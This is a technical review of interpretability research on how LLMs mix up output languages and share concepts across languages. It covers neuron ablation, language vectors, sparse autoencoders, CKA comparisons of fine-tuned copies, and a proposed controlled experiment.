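Marchisio and colleagues also looked at the positions where Command R switched from Chinese to English, which they call confusion points. The model chose each token at random from the smallest group of top tokens that together held 75% of the probability. This group averaged 3.56 tokens at confusion points and 1.61 elsewhere. Some switches therefore happen because an English word is one of several plausible continuations and the model happens to draw it. They examined only nine confusion points, but making the sampling more random also lowered the word-level pass rate, from 97.2% with no randomness to 86.5% at the highest setting.

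The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B wrote at least one line in the wrong language in most of its answers to non-English prompts, which chance alone is unlikely to explain. Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, compared it with a version tuned on multilingual conversations. Whenever the English-centred model switched language, they replaced the first wrong token with the multilingual version's token and let the English-centred model continue. Its average line-level pass rate, the share of answers with every line in the right language, rose from 36.5% to 68.9%, compared with 96.8% for the multilingual version. In many cases, the model could write the rest of the answer in the right language after a single correction.

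The team used the tuned lens on Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Turkish responses to see where the two languages diverge inside the model. English tokens dominated the early and middle layers. In correct responses, target-language tokens overtook them in the last few layers, while in confused responses English stayed ahead. Some difference at the end is inevitable, because a model about to write an English word must favour English there. But its late appearance is informative, even though the tuned lens is trained to anticipate the final output.

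### Switching off a hundred neurons

Nie and colleagues then looked for MLP neurons that push the model towards the wrong token $w$. They scored each neuron by how much its output $v$ raises the token's log probability when added to the residual stream after the attention step:

$$\text{Imp}(v)=\log p(w\mid h+A+v)-\log p(w\mid h+A)$$

Here $h$ is the stream as it enters the layer and $A$ is what the attention heads add. The highest-scoring neurons were mostly in the final layers, partly because the score measures only direct effects, which favours late neurons.

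The team tried three ways of choosing 100 neurons and set their activations to zero while the model wrote. The table shows the average percentage of lines in the right language over 14 languages other than English:

| Neurons switched off | Lines in the right language |
|---|---|
| None | 35.7 |
| Most often among the 300 most important | 35.8 |
| Highest total importance | 67.1 |
| Largest fall in importance after multilingual tuning | 77.8 |
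| None, in the multilingual version | 97.9 |

The second row is a control, and shows that removing just any 100 prominent neurons does not help. Removing the best selection also worked on prompts from a different dataset, and barely reduced accuracy on two language-understanding tests. Accuracy fell from 46.4% to 44.9% on XNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and from 98.4% to 98.2% on classifying sentiment.

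Only Spanish, Portuguese, Italian and Chinese came within ten points of the multilingual version, and Korean rose from 23.5% to just 40.3%. These figures don't support the team's description of the result as on par with multilingual tuning for most languages.

The edit only removes something, so the ability to write Chinese or Spanish must already have been in the model, suppressed by these neurons. This is good evidence that English-centred tuning had not erased those languages. It is weaker evidence about what multilingual tuning changed, since a neuron can become less important because training changed its own weights or because earlier layers now activate it less.

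### How to find a language-specific neuron

Nie and colleagues selected neurons by their effect on a wrong token. A more common approach is to select neurons that are active mainly in one language. Tang and colleagues introduced the best-known version, language activation probability entropy (LAPE), in 2024, and Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*. LAPE estimates how often a neuron's activation is above zero in each language, then calculates an entropy from these rates. The calculation is the same as for Harrasse and colleagues' multilingual score, but without dividing by the largest possible value, so the maximum with four languages is $\log 4$, or 1.39.

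A low value means that the neuron is active mostly in one language or a few. Three invented neurons show what the number captures:

| Neuron | English | French | German | Spanish | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 60% | 5% | 5% | 0.72 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.39 |
| C | 0.5% | 6% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.72 |

A and C have the same entropy although C is rarely active, so low entropy alone doesn't show that a neuron is important for French. Entropy also depends on which languages the researchers test. A neuron that responds equally to French and Italian will look specific to French if they don't test Italian.

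Mondal and colleagues therefore tried another method, which ranks neurons by how often their activation exceeds a high percentile. The neurons it selected were largely different from LAPE's, so two reasonable definitions of "language-specific" can identify mostly different neurons in the same model.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* applies the entropy method to features instead of neurons. A feature counted as language-specific if it was active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in one language, and its rate in every other language was less than half as high. In Llama 3.2 1B, 540 of about two million features met these conditions across 15 languages, an average of 36 per language. Different thresholds would change the number, and requiring features to be active this often excludes those for rarer French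 or Korean constructions.

Most of the 540 features were in the middle to late layers, which fits the late language features that Harrasse and colleagues found in much smaller models. Features shared by nine or more languages were mostly in the early to middle layers. Suppressing one language's features made the model worse at predicting text in that language and affected the others relatively little. This was more selective than suppressing language-specific neurons. Strengthening a language's features often made the model write in that language, though in code it sometimes switched only the comments and left the programming commands in English. Strengthening them too much produced incoherent text.

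### Why tuning these neurons did not improve transfer

Mondal and colleagues tested whether training the neurons associated with a language improves a model's performance in that language. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B on English examples of a task and tested them in other languages. For Llama on XNLI, they tuned the English neurons, the test language's neurons, or both. Vietnamese accuracy was 80.2%, 80.1% and 80.1% respectively, compared with 80.5% when they did not single out language neurons. Hindi and Urdu results also hardly changed, and tuning randomly chosen neurons gave similar results.

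Mondal and colleagues suggest that the neurons serve several purposes, so a change meant for one language also disturbs information that the task needs. Two features of the experiment could explain the result more simply. The training examples were in English, which by definition activates Vietnamese neurons less often, so there was less signal to train them. The team also tuned the attention layers in every version, which may have taught the model the task well enough that the choice of neurons didn't matter.

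The task probably matters as well. XNLI is a classification task, so the model never has to write Vietnamese. Setting the language neurons selected by LAPE to zero barely affected XNLI in Llama. On XQuAD, where the answer is a piece of text in the target language, it reduced exact matches from 38% to 23% in Hindi and from 56% to 33% in Chinese. But zeroing the neurons selected by the percentile method caused almost no loss on either test. These results are compatible with the view that many language-specific neurons help to produce text in a language and contribute little to working out the answer.

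### Language vectors from before the tuning

Vectors offer another way to control the output language, and they allow a direct test of what survives instruction tuning. Lopo, Habibi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models*, studied the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B. They collected middle-layer activations for translated sentences, extracted the part that best separates the languages, and averaged it for each language. To move the model from English to Indonesian, for example, they subtracted the English vector and added the Indonesian one at every token of both the prompt and the answer, with each vector multiplied by 0.5. On the cross-lingual part of the confusion benchmark, the instruction-tuned model scored as follows:

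| Vectors added | Line-level pass rate | Word-level pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7 | 79.5 |
| From the base model | 85.3 | 80.6 |
| From the instruction-tuned model | 86.8 | 78.8 |

Vectors taken from the model before tuning worked almost as well as vectors taken from the tuned model. This intervention adds to the evidence from Bayazit and colleagues, who found that tuning barely changes which language a probe detects in the middle layers. The directions that separate languages seem to keep both their position and their effect after tuning.

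The test covers one very small model, and a fairly strong intervention might work even if the old and new directions matched only roughly. Answers in the right language could also still be poor. Native speakers rated the Thai text that the model wrote after this intervention on English prompts, and its naturalness averaged 1.1 on a scale from 1 to 5.

### Training only the last layers

Tamo and colleagues tried to correct the output language by fine-tuning only the last two layers of Qwen-3-32B, about 5% of its weights. They used 2,500 correctly answered MMLU questions on business subjects, a fifth of them reserved for validation, with reasoning written in the language of each question. They then tested the model on the other MMLU subjects, and on MGSM and XQuAD:

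| Measure | Before | Last two layers | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU with English instructions: right language | 8.4 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| MMLU with English instructions: accuracy | 60.5 | 74.4 | 78.8 |
| MGSM in the target language: right language | 65.6 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| MGSM in the target language: accuracy | 66.6 | 86.8 | 90.5 |

Tuning the last two layers corrected the language about as well as tuning all the weights. The team also tuned randomly selected layers as a control, but that model's accuracy fell to almost zero. The training seems to have broken the model, so the control is weak evidence about which layers determine the language.

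The middle layers were frozen during the tuning, so they had to give the same activations for the same prompt, regardless of changes to the last two layers. The team presents the middle layers' unchanged similarity across languages as evidence that the correction left the shared processing intact, but that similarity could not have changed while the layers were frozen.

After training with all but the last two layers frozen, Qwen solved 86.8% of the maths problems, almost always in the right language. The frozen layers must already have computed enough from the question for a correct answer in the target language, even though the model had often answered in English before.

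### An English default before any instruction tuning

Language vectors change the output language from the middle of the network, while late neurons and the last layers change it near the end. An intervention that works at some depth therefore doesn't prove that the fault arose there, because a later layer can compensate for an earlier one. The patching results of Qian and Scherrer give a possible order of events. They repeated their Gemma experiment in two other models and found the same sequence. The table gives the layer at which copying the state of the last prompt token first had each effect:

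| Model | Layers | Switch to English | Content of the sentence | Particular target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The English default appears just before the content, and the model switches to another language several layers later. In Llama, the first two stages overlap somewhat because the switch to English is gradual and the matching sentence already has a small advantage during it.

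All three are base models, so English instruction tuning can't have created this default. It may strengthen the default, or weaken the later step that replaces English with the user's language. The late divergence in Llama 3 8B suggests that it weakens the later step, but nobody has run the patching experiment on the instruction-tuned versions.

The later step is also harder to control from the last prompt token. A patch aimed at English succeeded in 68% to 94% of cases, depending on the language pair. A patch from a Swedish translation into a Norwegian one succeeded in at most 12% of cases, and a patch from a Russian translation into a Ukrainian one succeeded in 8%. Qian and Scherrer caution that other positions in the prompt may carry the rest of the signal.

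### What would reveal a separate concept circuit

Suppose a model tuned on English data receives *Le contraire de "petit" est "* and answers "large". It has produced the correct opposite, but in English instead of French. This error is therefore not evidence that tuning has destroyed the concept or given French a separate circuit for it. It also doesn't prove that French and English share a circuit, since a separate French circuit could also end in an English word.

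A simple next step is to make the model answer in French, for example by adding a French language vector. If it then writes "grand", only the choice of language had failed. If it writes a wrong French word, although the base model gave the right one and the tuned model still answers correctly in English, tuning has damaged something that French needs, which could be the concept itself or the step from the concept to the French word. Nie and colleagues ran a similar test, but they counted lines in the right language and did not score whether the answers were correct.

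Evidence for a separate circuit would have to come from a concept swap. In the base model, copying "hot" from an English prompt into the French prompt should change the answer to "froid" ("cold"). If this stopped working after tuning but copying "hot" from another French prompt still worked, the French answer would depend on a signal that English no longer supplies. Copying an unrelated word, like the mismatched sentences Qian and Scherrer used, would show whether the concept itself caused the change.

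## One base model fine-tuned on different languages

To learn how English fine-tuning changes the way a model handles French or Arabic, it helps to have a second copy of the base model that was fine-tuned the same way in other languages. The copies start from identical weights, so any difference between them must come from the fine-tuning, including its random variation. Most experiments of this kind measure only accuracy, but a few also examine the copies' internals.

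### Adding a second language to English

Dhaliwal and colleagues fine-tuned five base models on 22 language mixtures for each of two tasks, for a total of 220 training runs. The models were Qwen-3 with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion. One task was solving school maths problems with written-out reasoning. The other was calling a software tool, where an answer counted as correct only if the tool's name and every argument matched exactly.

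The mixtures had between one and ten languages. Each language contributed the same examples in translation, 10,000 for maths and about 3,000 for tools, so adding Swahili to an English dataset took no English away. The team tested the models in English, Spanish, Japanese, Bengali and Swahili, and also in Telugu, which was in none of the mixtures. The table compares English plus one other language with English alone:

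| Test language | Median gain in tool calling (points) | Median gain in maths (points) | Comparisons in which two languages did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| The added language | 9.3 | 8.4 | 87.5% |
| Another language, not in the training data | 3.4 | 1.6 | 74.4% |
| English | 0.9 | 3.4 | 75.0% |

Adding a second language to the fine-tuning data usually also helped with English and with languages outside the training data. This is more surprising than Swahili examples helping with Swahili, but we would expect it if the model shares some of what it learns in fine-tuning across languages.

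However, adding the second language also doubled the number of examples. At 512 examples per update, the maximum of six passes over the tool-calling data gives about 35 updates with English alone and about 70 with two languages. Some of the gain may therefore come from longer training, or from seeing each problem in two wordings. Adding English paraphrases instead of translations would help separate these explanations, and the paper leaves comparisons with a fixed amount of text to future work. There were also only ten English-only runs, one per model and task, and each served as the baseline for four bilingual runs, so an English run that scored low by chance would inflate the apparent gain in all four.

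As the number of training languages grew, accuracy generally kept rising in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, and levelled off in English, Spanish and Japanese. Only the smallest model got slightly worse, on tool calling, when the mixture grew beyond four or five languages. In a regression over all the results, having the test language in the training data was associated with a gain of about 9 points in accuracy, and going from one training language to ten with a gain of about 4 points.

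Some of the larger mixtures left out English. After tuning on six or nine other languages, the largest Qwen and Gemma models did about as well in English as versions tuned on English and one other language, or better. This result covers only two models and two tasks, and a statistical test on 250 maths problems could easily miss a difference of several points. Tuning on nine other languages matched direct training on Bengali and Swahili in only 62.5% of cases.

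Ji and Chen (2025), in *How many languages make good multilingual instruction tuning*, found much the same when they tuned BLOOM on 1 to 52 languages. Tuning on more languages helped, and accuracy often rose considerably when the test language was one of them.

### When English-only tuning transfers

English-only tuning can be worse than the alternatives and still work reasonably well in other languages. Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024), in *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, tuned Llama 2, whose pretraining was already mostly English, on 15,000 English instructions. They repeated this with a set of 1,000 carefully chosen English examples, and with the larger set plus machine translations into French, Portuguese and Russian. People then rated the answers from 0 to 2. These are the results for the 13-billion-parameter model, where "other" is the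 average of the three translated languages:

| Tuning data | Helpfulness: English / other | Right language: other | Factual accuracy: English / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 English examples | 1.77 / 1.35 | 1.87 | 1.80 / 1.46 |
| 1,000 English examples | 1.60 / 0.94 | 1.27 | 1.83 / 1.16 |
| 15,000 English examples and their translations | 1.79 / 1.09 | 1.96 | 1.79 / 1.24 |

The small dataset worked nearly as well as the large one in English, but much worse in the other languages. A developer who tested only in English could easily miss this difference. *Investigating Multilingual Instruction-Tuning* (2024) also found that a multilingual model with 7 billion parameters needed a large instruction dataset, and that parallel data in several languages improved cross-lingual instruction following by up to 9.9% over data in a single language.

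The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, mattered too. A rate that was too high made the model overfit to English and mix languages in its answers, while one that was too low made its answers less relevant. When Chirkova and Nikoulina chose the rate with other languages in mind, the model rarely answered in the wrong language. Some of the language confusion that Marchisio and colleagues found after English-only tuning may therefore depend on the training settings as well as the language of the data.

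Adding translations made the model more likely to answer in the right language, but its answers became less helpful and less accurate. The drop could be noise, since the human ratings cover only 30 instructions, though GPT-3.5's ratings of 113 instructions also fell. Dhaliwal and colleagues instead report gains, perhaps because their tasks have one right answer and a translated example still teaches the same procedure. Open-ended requests depend more on what the model already knows and on how natural the translated examples are.

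Factual accuracy was lower outside English with all three datasets. For example, the model explained the rules of American sports well in English but often made them up in other languages. Instruction tuning apparently taught it to answer in French without making everything it knew in English available in French.

### Centred kernel alignment

These experiments show how well learning transfers but not which layers change. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (Gain, Singh and Ekbal, 2026) compares eight copies of one model layer by layer, each fine-tuned for translation. Four copies translate from English into Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Telugu, and the other four do the reverse. The starting model, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, was already instruction-tuned. Each copy trained on 5 to 10 million sentence pairs, far more than the instruction datasets above contain.

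The comparison uses centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each sentence, the team averaged a layer's activations over the tokens, which gives a matrix with one row per sentence, $X$ for one model and $Y$ for the other. After subtracting each matrix's average row from all its rows, the similarity between the two models is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert\;\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert}$$

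The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 when the sentences have the same arrangement in both models, so that sentences close together in one are also close together in the other. Rotating all the activations or multiplying them by a constant doesn't change it. An invented example gives each of four sentences a single number, in which case CKA is just the squared correlation:

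| Model | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 | CKA with model A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| B | −3 | −3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| D | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Models A and B have no numbers in common, but both group sentence 1 with sentence 2 and sentence 3 with sentence 4. Model D groups the sentences differently.

### Similar on English text, different on the rest

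The next table shows how similar each copy was to the other three copies for the same direction, on average. The ranges cover the four Indian languages, and layer 36 is the last:

| Direction | Source text, layer 34 | Source text, layer 36 | Translation, layer 34 | Translation, layer 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Indian languages | 0.97–0.98 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.73–0.93 | 0.10–0.25 |
| Indian languages to English | 0.61–0.88 | 0.43–0.62 | 0.92–0.97 | 0.78–0.89 |

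The fine-tuned copies that translate from English represent the source text almost identically, whatever language they translate into. For the translated text, the similarity between their representations falls at the last layer, to 0.12 for Tamil and 0.10 for Telugu. Gain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes the late stage of generating text specific to the target language.

But when the copies translate into English, they differ more on the source text than on the translation. In both directions, then, they are most similar on the English text, perhaps partly because it is the only text they share. The paper doesn't specify whether the Hindi and Tamil copies were compared on the same sentences in the same language. If each copy processed its own language, some of the low similarity reflects the difference between Hindi and Tamil.

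Comparing each copy with the starting model avoids this problem, since both process the same text. Average similarity to the starting model stayed above 0.92 up to layer 27. On translations into the Indian languages, similarity was still 0.89 to 0.94 at layer 34, but only 0.15 to 0.29 at layer 36. On translations into English, it was 0.69 to 0.82 at layer 36. So comparing different languages does not fully explain the large change at the end, which is greatest in the languages that the starting model wrote badly. The small models that Harrasse and colleagues tuned on Arabic, German or Chinese also changed most in their late layers.

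The high similarity on English source text is less certain. The paper reports an average of 0.83 over layers 28 to 36, but more than 0.95 in each of the last three. The other six layers would then have to average about 0.76, lower than the layers before and after them, and the paper doesn't explain why. The figures for layers 34 and 35 are more relevant than the one for layer 36, whose output at the source words can't affect the translation because no later layer uses it.

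Gain and colleagues also measured how often each MLP neuron was active. The cosine similarity of these rates between copies was above 0.98 in most middle and upper layers, which they take as evidence against separate subnetworks for each language. But activation rates are never negative, so two long lists of them will often have a high cosine similarity even if they are only loosely related. The copies were more similar to each other than to the starting model, so the measure does detect some change, but it can't show whether a neuron has the same function in two copies.

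### Merging the copies

If tuning changes the weights in compatible ways for each language, it should be possible to combine the copies into one model. The merging methods that the team tried start from the difference between each copy's weights and the starting model's, then add some combination of these differences to the starting model. The results are average BLEU scores:

| Model | English to four Indian languages | Four Indian languages to English |
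|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.3 | 10.8 |
| One model tuned on all four languages together | 11.2 | 17.9 |
| Best merged model | 3.6 | 22.1 |
| Separate copies, each in its own language | 18.2 | 32.6 |

Merging preserved about half the gain for translation into English but less than a tenth for translation into the Indian languages. This fits the idea that tuning on different output languages leads to conflicting changes.

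To locate the conflict, the team replaced the merged model's last five layers with those from the copy for the required language. The average score for translation from English rose from 3.6 to 7.2, but only to 4.2 when they replaced five random earlier layers. The last layers therefore matter more than most, but restoring them recovered only about a quarter of what merging had lost. Most of the damage must also involve other layers, even though CKA found little change there.

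The conflict was much milder for German, French, Arabic and Ukrainian, which the starting model already wrote better. The best merged model averaged 20.9, up from 19.4 before tuning. Separately tuned copies averaged 24.8, as did a single model tuned on all four languages together. Since one set of weights can match the separate copies on average, the failure of merging doesn't show that the languages need separate circuits.

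Tuning on one language also affected which language the model wrote. When asked to translate into Tamil, the copy tuned to write Hindi scored 0.5 out of 100 on a measure of character overlap, compared with 24.1 for the starting model. The overlap was so low that the copy was probably writing in Hindi script. As with language confusion, we can't tell from such a low score whether the model still represents the meaning of Tamil words.

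### Four regional versions of one model

Chat models are usually tuned for more than translation. Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* describes a study of four versions of Tiny Aya, a 3.35-billion-parameter model designed for more than 70 languages. All four come from the same base model. Global has the most balanced tuning, while the others focus on South Asia (Fire), Africa and West Asia (Earth), and East and Southeast Asia (Water).

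The team trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on layer 28 of 36 for each of the four versions, using balanced text from 61 languages. In every version, 76% to 79% of the features were active across many languages and scripts. The number specific to one language varied little, from 197 to 233. This suggests that regional tuning mostly changed how the model used existing features and created few new ones.

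The team warns that the comparison can't settle this. Each autoencoder learned its own dictionary, so feature 500 in Fire has no particular relation to feature 500 in Water. Two versions could each have 200 language-specific features and share none of them. Autoencoders of the same size, trained on the same text, might also find similar proportions regardless of what the tuning had done. The team plans to train a joint dictionary for two models, which would make it possible to match their features.

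The study also compares the four tuned versions only with each other, so it would miss any change from the base model that all four share. The autoencoders' training text lacked six African languages, including Hausa and Zulu, so the comparison is least informative for Earth.

Even the count of language-specific features depended on a correction for how many features each language activates. An Irish word or word piece activates about 645 features on average, compared with 143 for English and 90 for Gujarati. Before the team corrected for this, 752 of the 941 features that seemed specific to one language in Global belonged to Irish. After the correction, 93 of 226 did, and an apparent difference between Global and the other versions disappeared.

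The team also checked whether the activity of Global's Thai features was related to the quality of its Thai answers. Across 30 answers, there was almost no correlation (0.05, 95% confidence interval −0.31 to 0.41), though the sample is too small to rule out a moderate relationship. Features that track the output language can remain active even when the content is completely wrong. In one answer, the model described Ayutthaya, Thailand's former royal capital, as an Indian television actress, in perfectly grammatical Thai.

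### Training that increases overlap with English

Tuning can also change how a model processes its input. In *SLAM*, Fan, Mu and colleagues (2025) started from MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 tuned on English maths problems. They trained only the MLPs in its first six layers to translate maths text from nine languages into English. In the 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy across ten languages then rose from 38.4% to 49.6%. Accuracy in Swahili rose from 5.2% to 40.0%, while accuracy in English barely changed, from 65.5% to 64.8%.

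The later layers were frozen, so they could already solve many of the Swahili problems once the early layers supplied the question in a usable form. This fits Tamo and colleagues' result from tuning only the last two layers of Qwen-3-32B. In both cases the frozen layers apparently work for several languages. It isn't clear whether they use language-neutral concepts or something closer to English, especially since *SLAM* trained the model to translate into English.

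After the training, the neurons active for other languages overlapped more with those active for English. Fan and colleagues believe that this improves the model's understanding of the questions, but they didn't manipulate the overlap separately. Overlap would probably rise anyway when a model learns to translate other languages into English, so we can't infer much about ordinary English instruction tuning from this result.

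Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More from Less*, used similar training data but tested languages that were not in it. They tuned Mistral 7B to translate product reviews into English, without telling it whether the reviews were positive or negative. They then tested whether it could classify reviews in 20 languages, using a few examples in the prompt. Guessing would score 50%:

| Languages translated into English | Icelandic | Swahili | Hindi | Thai | Bengali |
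|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 58.0 | 81.6 | 83.0 | 71.0 |
| Chinese | 84.0 | 75.8 | 88.8 | 88.4 | 81.0 |
| Swahili | 72.0 | 81.2 | 64.4 | 51.4 | 54.0 |
| Swahili and Hindi | 71.8 | 77.6 | 89.8 | 87.0 | 79.4 |

Training on Chinese improved performance in all five languages, but training on Swahili alone reduced performance in Thai and Bengali almost to chance. Adding Hindi reversed that drop. Fine-tuning on one language can therefore help or harm performance in languages absent from the tuning data, and an average over all 20 would hide this.

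The internal measurements are harder to interpret. After tuning, the logit lens showed more English in the middle layers. Activations for low-resource languages became more strongly correlated with those for other languages, but in a two-dimensional projection the languages moved further apart. Accuracy also improved when the model learned to translate into Chinese instead of English. With Swahili and Hindi as the source languages, average accuracy across the 20 languages rose from 87.1% to 90.6% with Chinese as the target and to 90.2% with English.

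Earlier work on multilingual BERT, which labels text but doesn't generate it, also found that fine-tuning preserved shared representations. *First Align, then Predict* (Muller et al., 2021) found that the similarity between English sentences and their Russian translations, measured by CKA, varied across layers in much the same way before and after fine-tuning. Resetting the first two layers to random weights before fine-tuning on English lowered parsing scores in other languages by 15.8 points on average, while resetting the last two raised them by 1 point.

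All these experiments rely mainly on concepts the models had already learned in pretraining, whereas models learn to refuse harmful requests largely in fine-tuning. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found similar representations of refusal across languages, but Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found that the similarity is weaker for some low-resource languages.

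## How to test whether fine-tuning changed the sharing

None of the experiments so far shows whether English fine-tuning changes which concept circuits languages share. A convincing test would both control the tuning data and examine the model's circuits. It would need only one open base model and fairly small fine-tuning runs.

### One base model and two sets of tuning data

Suppose we want to test whether fine-tuning on English changes how English, French, Finnish and Chinese share the circuit for opposites. The base model should be highly multilingual, like Apertus 8B, because fine-tuning on English might change little in a model already trained mostly on English, like Llama 2.

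The researchers start with 20,000 English instructions and answers, and translate them into the other three languages. One version of the model trains on all 20,000 in English, and the other trains on the same 20,000 with a quarter in each language. Each version trains on each instruction once, whereas in Dhaliwal and colleagues' experiments, adding a second language also doubled the number of examples. Neither dataset should contain exercises on opposites, because French exercises would train the French circuit directly.

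Matching the number of tokens is harder, because the same text takes more tokens in some languages. Suppose the English data comes to 4 million tokens and the mixed data to 5 million. The team can match content and training steps, then train a second English version that adds a million tokens of paraphrases to the English data but uses the same number of steps. If the two English versions give similar results, the difference in tokens probably doesn't matter.

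The two datasets also differ in how natural their text is, because three-quarters of the mixed data is machine-translated. The team can translate the English data into another language and back, so that both versions of the model learn from slightly unnatural text. Both should also use the same learning rate, chosen for accuracy in all four languages. Chirkova and Nikoulina found that a high rate can itself make a model overfit to English.

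### Subtracting the control concept

Let $S$ be the similarity between two languages, such as the correlation between their maps of important attention heads. The team measures it for opposites and for a control task with the same kind of prompt, such as repeating "petit" instead of giving its opposite. The contrast is

$$C=\left(S^{\text{opposites}}_{\text{English}}-S^{\text{opposites}}_{\text{mixed}}\right)-\left(S^{\text{repeating}}_{\text{English}}-S^{\text{repeating}}_{\text{mixed}}\right)$$

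The subscripts give the tuning data. Some invented results for English and French:

| Task | English-only tuning | Mixed tuning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 0.52 | 0.61 | −0.09 |
| Repeating | 0.70 | 0.74 | −0.04 |

The contrast is −0.09 − (−0.04) = −0.05. Almost half of the apparent loss of sharing also occurred when the model only had to repeat a word, so that part has nothing to do with opposites and may come from heads that are important across tasks.

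The contrast can also hide a real effect. If English tuning separated French from English in every task, the two differences would cancel out, so the team should report both. They also need the base model's similarity to tell which tuning changed it. If it was 0.61, English tuning lowered the similarity, but if it was 0.52, mixed tuning raised it.

One run of each version isn't enough, because the order of the training examples alone can change the result. Suppose five pairs of runs with different random orders give contrasts of −0.07, −0.01, −0.06, −0.08 and −0.03. Their mean is −0.05, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.09 to −0.01. Testing thousands more prompts wouldn't replace the extra runs, because results from one model don't show how much another run would differ.

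### Correcting for noisy maps

If tuning makes the effects of heads smaller, similarity may fall only because the maps become noisier, the same problem as in the comparison with Swedish. To estimate the noise, the team can make two maps for each language from separate sets of prompts. The correlation between the two maps is the language's reliability, $R$. A standard correction then divides the similarity of languages $A$ and $B$ by the geometric mean of their reliabilities:

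$$S_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{S_{AB}}{\sqrt{R_A R_B}}$$

In this invented example, both languages have the same reliability:

| | Measured similarity | Reliability of each language | Corrected similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| After tuning | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

The measured similarity falls by 0.05, but the fall disappears after the correction. The lower reliability could still mean that the circuit has become weaker in both languages.

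If reliability is only 0.30, the correction more than triples any error in the measured similarity. The team should also compare the English map from one set of words with the French map from the other. Otherwise, anything peculiar to a translation pair such as "small" and "petit" raises the similarity between languages but not the reliability, which makes the corrected value too high.

The correction also works best with signed effects. Gidi and colleagues used absolute values, which turn random errors into positive numbers. If the same heads are noisy in every language, those errors alone can make two maps look similar.

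### Tokenisation, script and test translations

Both versions of the model use the same tokeniser and test prompts, so subtracting one version's results from the other's largely removes any fixed effects of tokenisation, script or translation. Comparing two different models doesn't remove these effects in the same way. The effects still matter if tuning changes them. For example, English tuning might strengthen the processing of Latin letters and so help French more than Chinese.

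To check the effect of script, the team could include a language such as Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) cites a finding that text in a non-Latin script and the same text in Latin letters activate largely different features. If the two Serbian versions share fewer features after English fine-tuning, the change comes from the script, since the language is the same.

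The main test should leave out words spelled the same or nearly the same in different languages, which need separate treatment. The French for "hotel" is "hôtel" and the German is "Hotel", so a swap between these languages could succeed because of the spelling instead of the concept.

Tokenisation also affects where researchers can patch. If "contraire" takes three tokens and "opposite" takes one, the positions in the two prompts don't match one to one. Multiple-choice questions avoid this, because the prompts can end with the same few tokens and the answer is a letter in every language. But the activation may then contain the letter instead of the meaning, so this design needs a separate control.

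Test prompts first written in English may also favour English. Native speakers of the other languages can write half of the prompts in their own languages, and translators can put those into English. If similarity falls only for prompts first written in English, poor translation is a likely cause.

### Unequal accuracy and filtered prompts

English-only tuning will probably leave the model less accurate in French than mixed tuning does. Lower accuracy alone could make its French and English representations less similar, because models seem to represent a question less like its English version when they answer it incorrectly. *Can you map it to English?* (Ravisankar, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in both English and another language with questions that it answered correctly only in English. The first group was more closely aligned with English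 in 30 of 33 comparisons, but the difference was statistically significant in only eight.

Many studies deal with unequal accuracy by keeping only prompts that the model gets right. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, started with 250 maths problems and kept only those that a model solved in all six languages tested. That left 202 problems for Qwen3-4B and 60 for Llama 3.2 3B, so the Llama results cover less than a quarter of the problems, probably the easier ones. Bogdanov and Huang acknowledge that their results apply only to successful reasoning.

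Filtering after tuning is riskier still, because it can hide the damage from tuning. The team should analyse all the prompts, then those that the base model got right, then those that every version got right, and report how many are in each set. They could also compare the English version with an earlier checkpoint of the mixed version that has the same accuracy in French. That checkpoint has had less training, so this comparison can only supplement the main one.

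### Similarity without any shared weights

A high similarity score does not show that two languages share anything in the network. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) used CKA to compare how pairs of Goldfish models represent translations of the same sentences. Each model was trained on separate text in a single language, and the models have no weights in common.

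In the control, one language's sentences stayed in order and the other's were shuffled, so that the pairs were no longer translations. Across 36 language pairs, the last layers had an average CKA of 0.78 with translated sentences and 0.17 with shuffled ones. A CKA of 0.78 between English and French in a multilingual model would be weak evidence of a shared circuit, because separate models reach it too.

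The shuffled score also varies between languages. In the middle layer, CKA with English was 0.80 for Uzbek and 0.81 for Amharic, but the shuffled scores were 0.25 and 0.41. More of Amharic's similarity to English was therefore unrelated to the meaning of the sentences.

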